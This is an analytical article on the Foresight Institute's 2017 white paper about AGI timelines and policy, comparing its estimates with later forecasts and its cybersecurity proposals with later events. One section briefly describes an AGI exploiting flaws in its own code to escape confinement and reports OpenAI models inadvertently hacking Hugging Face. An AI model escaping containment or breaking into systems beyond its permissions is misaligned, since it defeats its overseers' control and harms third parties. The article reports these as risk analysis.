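# The Foresight Institute's 2017 white paper on AGI timeframes and policy

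## The 2017 workshop, its white paper and its definitions of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do a very wide range of intellectual tasks at or above the human level. On 10 August 2017 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation based in San Francisco, held a workshop there for researchers from AI safety groups and AI laboratories to discuss when AGI might arrive and how policy should respond. The white paper on the meeting, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, 2017), came out that November and reports the participants' estimates, the dangers they saw on the way to AGI and their ideas for getting rival developers to cooperate.

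### The meeting

Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded Foresight in 1986. It has worked longest on nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines at the molecular scale, and was called the Foresight Nanotech Institute from 2005 to 2009. By 2017 it listed nanotechnology, cybersecurity and AI as technologies whose benefits it wanted to support and whose harms it wanted to avoid. Besides awarding prizes and fellowships, it ran invitational workshops for specialists from different fields, and the AGI meeting was one of these.

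The organisers had noticed that some researchers' timelines were getting shorter. A timeline, in this literature, is an estimate of when AGI will arrive, ideally a probability distribution over years. According to *Intelligent Workshops Reports*, the Foresight Institute's page on its past meetings, they called the workshop because there was less time to draft policies for AGI's arrival if it was closer than researchers had supposed.

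The white paper lists 22 participants. Twelve came from groups that study the risks of advanced AI or threats to human survival more generally. Four of these were from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. The Future of Life Institute, AI Impacts (which researches the future of AI) and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had two each, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI had one each. Only three participants worked at AI laboratories: Tom Brown and Melody Guan at Google Brain, and Durk Kingma at OpenAI. Duettmann, Peterson and Mark S. Miller were from Foresight itself. The other four were Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, Brewster Kahle of the Internet Archive, Tom Kalil of UC Berkeley, and Jim O'Neill, formerly of the US Department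 of Health and Human Services.

The gaps in this list may have limited the discussion. No one from DeepMind, Google's other major AI laboratory, is listed. Every listed organisation is American or British, although cooperation between the United States and China was one of the main topics. Only O'Neill is listed as affiliated with a government department, though the paper ends with recommendations to governments.

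The Future of Life Institute's *FLI August 2017 Newsletter* (2017) provides some outside confirmation that the meeting took place. It reports that Richard Mallah and Anthony Aguirre attended a Foresight workshop on "AGI Timelines and dynamics" in San Francisco that month. They had also attended the effective altruism movement's annual conference, held in the city the same month, with speakers from AI Impacts, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The conference may help explain how Foresight could bring together so many people from these groups, some of them based in England, for a single day.

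### The white paper and its successors

Duettmann, the paper's only named author, worked at Foresight and took part in the discussion she summarised. She is now the institute's president and chief executive. According to Foresight Institute's *Allison Duettmann Introduction Molecular Systems Design Workshop 2023*, she has a master's degree in philosophy and public policy from the London School of Economics, with a focus on AI safety. The paper's cover has the title "Timeframes & Policy", but the citation suggested on the next page has "Timelines & Policy", so a search for one title may miss references under the other.

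After a page on definitions, the paper discusses timelines, including reasons to distrust them and arguments for speeding AGI up or slowing it down. It then covers three sources of danger: insecure computer systems, near-term uses of narrow AI, and competition among AGI developers. The conclusion reviews these topics and adds general advice to governments and topics for later meetings.

Most participants wanted such meetings to happen more regularly, and Foresight held two more. In a workshop survey, 72% of respondents chose coordination on the path to AGI, especially among the great powers, as the subject of the next one. The resulting report, *Artificial General Intelligence: Coordination & Great Powers*, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, lists 51 participants, twelve of whom had also been on the 2017 list. The third meeting took place in San Francisco on 20 June 2019. *Artificial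 General Intelligence: Toward Cooperation*, by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, describes it as a search for concrete strategies to follow up the 2018 discussion. Foresight then announced a fourth meeting for 20 March 2020. It has continued to hold workshops on AI and other technologies, and its *Workshops* page lists events as recent as July 2026.

Both later reports link to the 2017 paper and describe it as the start of the series. No independent work is known to cite it, and no influence on governments or laboratories has been documented. People from OpenAI and Google Brain attended the workshop, which shows that the organisers had access to those laboratories, but not that anyone there acted on the paper's recommendations.

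### The paper as evidence

Duettmann says openly that the meeting was held to start a dialogue and find ways to cooperate. It was not meant to produce a consensus, and participants reached none on several large questions. Her paper is therefore closer to the minutes of an invited discussion than to a survey. It includes no questionnaire or individual forecasts, and she does not explain how she combined what people told her.

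This limits how readers can use the statements about timing. Duettmann writes, for instance, that "many participants" gave significant probability to AGI arriving within 25 years. In a group of 22, "many" might mean eight people or eighteen, and "significant" might mean a probability of 10% or 50%. Participants evidently had probability distributions in mind, since Duettmann refers to them repeatedly, but without seeing those distributions, readers cannot calculate a median, check her summary against the answers, or score each person's forecast.

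Duettmann also doesn't say who held most of the opinions in the paper, attributing them to "some participants" unless there is a reference to a published work. In 2019 the discussions followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear at a meeting but not reveal who said it. Duettmann mentions no such rule for 2017, but readers still cannot tell, for example, whether the three people from AI laboratories expected AGI sooner than the rest did.

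Foresight called the meeting because some researchers' timelines had shortened, and then invited people largely from circles that discussed such timelines daily. When the paper reports a trend toward shorter timeframes, it is partly repeating the premise of the meeting. The finding might still be correct, but a group chosen this way cannot show whether AI researchers in general had changed their minds.

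A large survey of machine learning researchers was already a better instrument for that purpose, and two of the workshop's participants, Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, had written it with three colleagues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) asked researchers to predict when AI would outperform people at various activities. Duettmann cites the survey as one that made a significant effort to avoid known biases. The overlap matters to anyone who wants to treat the two documents as independent evidence. Besides Grace and Salvatier, the workshop included four people from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre with which Grace and two of her other co-authors were affiliated. If the workshop's estimates resembled the survey's, one reason could be that the participants knew the survey well.

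In her discussion of forecasting, Duettmann warns that one person's position can spread through a close intellectual community like a rumour, until others lose track of its source and count it several times. She recommends giving weight to dissenting views and seeking out independent sources of information. The meeting did better on the first recommendation than the second, since the paper records minority opinions with some care but draws them from a fairly small circle.

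Duettmann, who belonged to the host organisation, wrote the 2017 white paper alone. The 2018 report has ten named authors and the 2019 report twenty, and in 2019 session chairs often wrote the summaries themselves. In the sections on definitions, cybersecurity and social unrest, Duettmann cites a paper on decentralised ways of reducing catastrophic risks, which she had written with Peterson and Miller and which Foresight had presented at a colloquium in Los Angeles in March 2017. Nothing suggests that she distorted what others said, but a proposal's prominence in the white paper is a poor guide to how many participants supported it.

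For these reasons, the white paper is weak evidence about when AGI was likely to arrive, but much stronger evidence about which possibilities a well-connected group of specialists took seriously in the summer of 2017. The lack of consensus makes it more useful for the second purpose, because Duettmann could present conflicting positions that a joint statement would have had to drop or soften.

### What the participants meant by AGI

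The disagreement began with what AGI meant. As a starting definition of AGI, the organisers proposed the one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had given for superintelligence in 2014: an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. This is a very high bar, because it excludes both a machine that only equals people and one that far surpasses them in mathematics and chemistry but not in most other fields.

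Some participants objected that the meeting should not conflate AGI with superintelligence. The paper refers readers to a 2013 article by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser for a more careful treatment of AGI, which Duettmann calls the harder of the two terms to define. The paper also cites Muehlhauser's later review of AI timelines, published by Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The milestone in that review is an AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a standard taken from a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom. This is a lower bar than the definition the organisers started from, which also came from Bostrom's work.

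Another group held that the relevant superintelligence is civilisation as a whole, made up of human and machine intelligences working together. It already outperforms any single person in almost every field, since no individual could design an airliner, run a hospital and feed a city. Duettmann cites her paper with Peterson and Miller for this view, so the host organisation had a definition of its own that differed from the one it had proposed for the day. If civilisation is already a superintelligence, new machines will join it, and the important question becomes how its human and machine members will deal with one another. But this definition gives little help in predicting when a machine will be able to do a scientist's job.

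Kahle had made a related suggestion in a 2014 blog post, where he called corporations the first generation of AIs. The comparison concerns artificial intelligence in general, and Duettmann does not present it as a definition of AGI. It does show that the word "artificial" can describe more than computers.

At the end of the definitions page, Duettmann questions whether humans should be the measure at all. She writes that human intelligence is itself not fully general, because the brain has physical limits and evolution has left it with biases. This is a fair point, but the paper offers no other standard. It defines narrow AI as AI that performs one or more tasks very well without being general. The words "or more" make the difference between narrow and general AI a matter of degree, and the paper does not specify how many tasks a system must master to count as general.

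Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on how the term is defined, as an invented example shows. Suppose several people in 2017 all expect a seed AGI in 2027, meaning a system, limited at first, that improves itself by rewriting its own code without human help. They also all expect that in 2040 an AI will do most jobs as well as a typical worker, and that in 2055 one will far exceed people in nearly everything. Asked how many years remain until AGI, they could still answer 10, 23 or 38, depending on which of these systems they count as AGI.

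| What the person is waiting for | Answer in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense | 38 years |
| AI that does most professions as well as a typical person | 23 years |
| A seed AGI | 10 years |
| Civilisation as a superintelligence | 0 years |
| The first AIs, if corporations count | 0 years |

The workshop's estimates of the time until AGI ranged from 0 to 80 years. Duettmann explains that some of the zeros referred to civilisation as an existing superintelligence, and others to a primitive, unambitious form of AGI that already existed "in the working definition". The second meaning is puzzling, because nothing primitive could satisfy Bostrom's definition. The most likely explanation is that the working definition loosened during the day and people went on using the same word for different things.

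The width of that range therefore reflects both different expectations about technology and different definitions of AGI, and the two cannot be separated because the paper does not match answers to definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explicitly sets out to distinguish substantive disputes from definitional confusion. It adds that even under a shared definition, the first demonstration of a capability, its deployment and the transformation of society may come at different times. Duettmann does not specify which of these the participants were dating. Someone who expected a laboratory to demonstrate AGI in 2035 and most companies to be using it by 2045 could have answered either 18 years or 28.

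## When participants expected AGI, and how later forecasts compare

### The estimates and their dates

The workshop's range of 0 to 80 years puts the arrival of AGI at 2097 at the latest. Duettmann reports that participants gave "considerable weight" to AGI taking more than 25 years, or arriving after August 2042. Many also gave significant probability to an earlier date. There was "non-negligible consideration" of an extremely early arrival, in 5 to 10 years, or between August 2022 and August 2027.

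Participants also considered a seed AGI a likely way for AGI to arrive. Duettmann writes that timelines could be especially short, potentially 10 to 25 years (2027 to 2042), because such a system could start out primitive.

Nobody can score these estimates properly, because the answers of 0 years described things that already existed and the others came without probabilities. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose one participant's "non-negligible" chance of AGI by August 2027 was 2% and another's was 15%. They would score 0.96 and 0.72 if AGI arrives by then, and 0.0004 and 0.02 if it doesn't. The white paper's phrase could describe either estimate. Its wording also leaves unclear whether the group's median fell before or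 after 2042, since a 70 to 30 split in either direction would fit.

### Reasons for doubt

Duettmann gives more space to reasons for distrusting such estimates than to the estimates themselves. She suggests that availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, could make people underestimate the speed of AI progress. The planning fallacy, the tendency to expect projects to finish sooner than they do, could make them overestimate it. Because these biases push in opposite directions, knowing about them doesn't tell a forecaster whether to move an estimate earlier or later. Experts have them too, so people can trust a survey of experts more than they should.

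Forecasters usually improve by finding out how their predictions turned out, but someone who predicts AGI for 2050 must wait a long time to find out. Duettmann therefore suggests predicting earlier events that would make AGI more likely. Forecasters now do roughly this when they predict scores on AI benchmarks.

Her warning about close communities counting one opinion several times still applies. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward in November, mainly because of a report on Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), cites the same METR work early in the case for expecting superintelligence by 2030, so the two forecasts are not independent evidence.

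Duettmann's last reason for doubt is that the date of AGI depends on what people do. Research, agreements between developers and political events can all change it, and a forecast that sounds fixed could make people give up on influencing the date. Forecasters can partly address this by stating what their dates assume. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give dates that assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which leaves open whether governments or companies will choose to slow it down.

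### Models and analogies

Participants also suggested that explicit models could improve estimates, though the results would depend on which factors a forecaster considered important. One factor that favours an early date is that researchers are pursuing several approaches to AGI, and only one has to succeed. If five approaches each had an independent 10% chance of succeeding by a given year, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The chance is lower if the approaches share an obstacle, because they will then tend to fail together. The white paper mentions the possible obstacle that intelligence may depend on a lot of wiring produced by evolution, like the wiring that lets a giraffe walk soon after birth. Programmers would then have to reproduce that wiring.

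Forecasts also depend on views about hardware. Some forecasters think better software will be enough for AGI, while others think it will first require more powerful computers or entirely new kinds, such as machines that calculate with light.

Researchers also compared AGI with other hard scientific problems:

- A theory of quantum gravity could take many more decades, but what it mainly lacks is insight, so a breakthrough could come sooner.
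- Building a living cell from scratch is a problem scientists understand well enough to know that it will take many decades.
- Quantum computers are very difficult to build, but steady refinement of current techniques could plausibly succeed within several decades.

Many researchers had thought AI combined the difficulties of the first two. By 2017, Duettmann writes, they considered the comparison with quantum computers more likely than before. This was a good judgement. In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd predicted that four existing methods would keep producing gains through 2028: initial training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and software that lets them act as agents (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). All four have produced gains so far.

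The white paper contains no worked model, but forecasters have since built some. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published a simple model of when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model starts with the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers and assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. With a doubling time of 10 months, it would arrive in early 2030. The model can easily be wrong, but readers who disagree with the date can identify which estimate they dispute.

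### Language processing as a milestone

Duettmann recommended tracking progress through general milestones and gave natural language processing as an example of a field too narrow to be a good indicator. A seed AGI might handle language badly at first but learn quickly, so it would initially do worse on a language test than a narrow system built for the purpose, despite being the better candidate for AGI. She related this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when people make it a target.

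She was right that poor language ability would not have shown AGI to be distant. But progress in language was a very good sign of progress in general ability, because the most general AI systems so far grew out of models trained to predict text. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged how well AI did more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded at more than 70%. The improvement was broad, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few kinds of task. The researchers chose tasks that a language model could attempt, so their results don't cover physical work. Even so, progress in a narrow field would not have produced such broad gains.

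Foresight's 2019 meeting also missed this. In the report by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, the summary of the timelines session names optical computing as the most promising hardware advance and doesn't mention language models. GPT-2, an early large language model from OpenAI, came up in the next session, where participants discussed whether developers should publish systems that could produce spam or fake news.

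Goodhart's law has better predicted what happened to AI benchmarks. Leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between the best models within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Test questions have also turned up in training data. The white paper also suggested measuring how much AI shortens the time to the next scientific breakthrough. METR's report on Anthropic comes close to this by estimating how much AI is speeding up AI research.

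### Seed AGI and the automation of AI research

METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically (1.3 to 3 times was plausible), and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) rates automation from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, full autonomy. Anthropic places more than 90% of its AI research and development work at level 3 ("AI collaborates") or above, and reports that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code it adds to its codebase. In November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent labour for every human workday.

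This is still different from a seed AGI, which would need no human help, because Level 3 keeps people in the process. Today's models also write code and run experiments that a company uses to train the next model, rather than improving by rewriting themselves. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They wrote that AI systems had not yet been able to improve themselves recursively. The academics they interviewed were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies.

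AI's abilities have also developed in a different order than participants expected. They imagined a system that knew little and learned fast. Today's models can do a great deal, but Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that they lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work. AI research is becoming automatable after AI has become good at many other things. The white paper expected seed AGI early because it could start out primitive, and that reason has therefore not applied so far.

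Experts disagree about how much further this acceleration will go. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, gave 8%. Six years of progress in two would be three times the earlier pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic is already about two times, although it covers only one company and a much shorter period.

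The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 expected a longer wait. Asked when machines could do the job of an AI researcher, those who took their first degree in Europe gave a median answer of 80 years, compared with 109 for Asia and 124 for North America.

### Later forecasts

The workshop's early estimates look less unusual beside the same survey. Respondents who estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave a combined forecast of a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. The 10% forecast is not far from a "non-negligible" chance of AGI in 5 to 10 years. But the wording of a question can evidently move a forecast by decades. Other respondents answered a logically similar question about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached 50% only after 122 years.

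Foresight noticed timelines shortening in 2017, but the wider field was slow to follow. *Forecasting AI Progress* found no significant change overall in a 2019 survey, and people who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined forecast later, from 2062 to 2076. The large shift came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. According to RAND's report, the median forecast for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116.

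In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters about AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and expected this in 2050 if it happened before 2100. Without that condition, the forecast is later. A person with exactly these views would reach an overall 50% when the conditional forecast reached 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts' conditional forecast was 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so the overall median would probably fall in the late 2050s.

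The AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues' group, expects much faster progress. In November 2026 all the authors forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their view had changed quickly. In August even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7 times by November, but they took METR's findings to mean that this had happened. They warn that they wrote the update hurriedly and that it may contain modelling errors.

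The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop participants, from Duettmann | August 2017 | AGI, with no agreed definition | 0 to 80 years (up to 2097); no median |
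| Workshop participants, from Duettmann | August 2017 | Seed AGI | Potentially 2027 to 2042; no median |
| Grace and colleagues | May to June 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues | May to June 2016 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2138 |
| Later survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
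| Later survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
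| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 even if full automation took until 2040, so Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree less than their dates suggest.

Forecasters' track records also help in judging their forecasts. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium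 Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of those in September 2026.

Todd's comparison covers short-term forecasts, such as test scores and company revenue, so it doesn't directly test anyone's date for AGI. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet. Still, the comparison suggests that the dates from superforecasters and expert surveys are more likely to be too late than too early. The AI Futures Project's record is mixed. Todd cites the group's August estimate that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid progress. By November, however, the group calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

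### Planning without a date

Duettmann concludes that safety work should be useful across a broad range of timelines. Her premises are that nobody can reliably estimate when AGI will arrive and that experts' estimates differ greatly. Later forecasts support both. If both premises are true, a safety plan that works for only one arrival date is risky.

She adds that people should shift some effort towards work that matters if AGI comes soon. Even someone who expects a late arrival can accept this, because researchers will have decades to do postponed work if AGI comes in 2060 but no chance to catch up if it comes in 2028. She notes that the case is stronger if the same work would also help on longer timelines. This assumption is the most doubtful part of the argument, because methods designed for today's models might be useless for a very different system in 2060. She also doesn't think a long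 timeline would justify complacency, since nobody knows how long it will take to solve safety problems that range from ethics to cybersecurity.

The 2019 session on timelines reached a similar conclusion. Its summary in the report by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues recommends "no-regrets policies", which would suit the broadest possible set of outcomes even if nobody knew much about how likely each one was. To show how hard forecasting is, the summary claims there is no evidence that anyone correctly predicted the atom bomb even five years ahead. This is a poor example, because the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls explained how a uranium bomb could work in March 1940, more than five years before the first test. The session also recommended scenario planning, which doesn't depend on the atom bomb example.

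In a report that language models drafted under human direction and review, RAND advises using forecasts to structure scenarios. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and RAND thinks governments should prepare for AGI in the same way. Duettmann emphasises plans that hold up whatever happens, while RAND gives more importance to changing plans quickly. It recommends deciding in advance which events should prompt a review, such as AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 90% at level 3 or above may already meet that test, depending on whether "AI collaborates" counts as substantial automation, so such triggers need precise definitions to be useful.

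Some measures don't have to wait for a trigger because they would be worthwhile on any timeline. The white paper's clearest example is better computer security, which would protect power grids and other essential systems even if AGI never arrived.

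## The dangers expected before AGI from insecure computers and narrow AI

Participants did not try to narrow their timeline estimates. Duettmann reasons that people care when AGI will arrive mainly because it could cause a catastrophe, and that other technology could cause one sooner. Even narrow AI might do great harm if it had enough data. She therefore turns from dates to specific dangers, starting with insecure computers and narrow AI, which both existed in 2017.

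### Why an AGI with the right goals would still need secure computers

The cybersecurity argument starts from a generous assumption. Suppose researchers have solved the alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI goals that match what people want. The AGI still runs on hardware and other software, and it can pursue its goals reliably only if they work as intended. Duettmann describes three ways in which they might not:

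- Attackers could break in and sabotage or reprogram the AGI. Because AGI would give its owner an immense advantage, rivals would have strong reasons to try.
- An accidental error in the code could distort how the AGI carries out its goals.
- The AGI could exploit flaws in its own code, either to change itself in dangerous ways or to escape from a system meant to confine it.

Ordinary software has the same weaknesses, but its makers can usually repair the damage and release a fix. With AGI, a single failure might leave no chance of recovery, so Duettmann concludes that developers would need proof that the whole system is reliable. Computing in 2017 was a long way from that. She cites the security company Symantec, which in 2015 found about one new "zero-day" a week, twice the rate of the year before. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed.

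The argument works well for break-ins and accidental errors but less well for escape, because an AGI with the right goals would have little reason to break out. Escape is mainly a danger if alignment has failed, in which case security matters even more. Escape has also become less hypothetical. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner.

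Much of this reasoning comes from *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann. Insecure computers could also cause a catastrophe without AGI. The white paper's main example is an attack on the electricity grid. A long power cut would disrupt the food supply and make it hard to organise a response. A study by the University of Cambridge and the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that one regional attack could do more than $1 trillion of damage.

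Duettmann feared that AI would help attackers sooner than defenders, because attackers can use a new tool immediately while defenders must change a multi-trillion-dollar collection of existing systems. She thought politicians were unlikely to support rebuilding it. By 2026 AI was helping both sides. In an open letter that August, technology companies predicted that AI would carry out more attacks, and more complicated ones, but said it was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

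The clearest imbalance so far is between finding flaws and fixing them. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley Rein, warns that AI may find flaws faster than organisations can repair them. It quotes the acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calling for "ruthless prioritization".

### Contests for defenders

The white paper proposes rewarding hackers who report security flaws and holding contests in cyber defence. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had run a Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, but Duettmann objected that such contests tended to encourage work on cyberattacks.

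DARPA's next large contest came much closer to what she wanted. From 2023 to 2025, teams in its AI Cyber Challenge built systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers planted 70 flaws for the final. The teams found 54 (77%) and patched 43 (61%), according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*. They had found 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* gives lower figures for the final, 59% found and 43% patched.

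The systems took 45 minutes on average to patch a flaw, Axios reported, and they also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they patched only 11 of these, all in Java programs and none in C, which much essential software uses. The organisers set aside $1.4 million for teams that could show their tools at work in critical infrastructure, and DARPA says the tools are available as open source.

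The contest produced useful tools, but patches only work once someone installs them. An official from the health research agency that helped fund the contest told Air & Space Forces Magazine that patching software takes 491 days on average in health care. Cutting the time needed to write a patch from a week to 45 minutes would barely change that figure.

### Disclosure with a deadline

The US National Security Agency (NSA) collects information about software flaws, partly to use in spying. Duettmann suggested that it should privately tell the makers and users of the software about every flaw it knew, and announce a date on which it would publish any that remained. Companies would have a strong reason to act on the warning, since publication would leave those that ignored it open to attack.

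One obstacle is that the threat would fall on people who are slow for reasons other than negligence. If the NSA allowed 90 days and a hospital took the average 491, attackers would have the published details for 401 days before the hospital was safe. The other obstacle is the NSA's interest in keeping flaws secret. The US government decides which ones to reveal through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. It disclosed 39 in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of them after reconsidering cases from earlier years, according to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies. ODNI didn't know how many of the 39 had since been patched. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* points out that the process also has loopholes, and the public figures don't show how many flaws the government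 kept secret. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the process must change because of the number of flaws AI is about to uncover.

The closest thing to Duettmann's proposal is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House (2026) launched in July. It collects and checks reports of flaws found by AI, then passes them to the organisations that can fix the flaws. Participation is voluntary, whereas Duettmann's proposal relied on the threat of publication. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

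While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the companies reported them to the US government. On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. Three days later the two companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic 2026) that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

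Duettmann's plan and the December disclosure both begin with a private warning, but the companies have set no date for publishing the details. The government has set deadlines for replacing old cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, describe a June executive order that gives agencies until 2035 to finish, but only until 2030 and 2031 for parts of their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027.

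Duettmann's deadline would have worked badly in this case, because no single company can repair an algorithm that much of the internet shares the way a maker can patch a faulty program. Everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it, and publication would expose whoever was slowest. The NSA says adversaries are already recording encrypted messages in the hope of decrypting them later, and even a quick replacement can't protect the messages they already have.

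Secrecy has also done harm. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that people are panicking because they lack solid information, and that a rushed switch could take important systems offline. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Specialists soon began inferring from the NSA's guidance which algorithms were affected, so silence may hide less from a capable attacker than from the public. Soghoian also notes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, a question that would not arise if the agency had followed Duettmann's plan since 2017.

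Anthropic had been more open about earlier findings, probably because they did not threaten systems in use. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, and in November Anthropic published work on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Soghoian, citing Reuters, reports that the NSA has since shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and wants a "first look" at any future findings. The companies had argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

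As far as the public knows, defenders learned of these weaknesses first, which is the reverse of the danger the white paper describes. The benefit depends on how quickly everyone else switches.

### Rebuilding on safer foundations

Duettmann argues that most of the techniques for building secure computers have existed since the 1960s and 1970s. One example is capability-based security, in which a program can use only the files and functions it has explicit permission to use. She also recommends formally verified software, for which engineers state exactly what a program must do and then prove mathematically that the code does it. Her best example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to everything else). It has such a proof, and it also withstood a full-scale simulated attack, which she says no other software had done.

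A secure core doesn't secure the applications above it or the chips below it. Society would have to rebuild most of its computing on top of such components. Duettmann suggested testing whether AI could write the necessary proofs faster, but noted that people had struggled to specify security problems in a form AI could interpret.

AI has since become very good at writing proofs, but writing the specification is still difficult. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the value of a machine-checked proof depends on how the theorem is stated, which human experts often have to check. If engineers forget to rule out a kind of attack in the specification, a flawless proof gives no protection against it.

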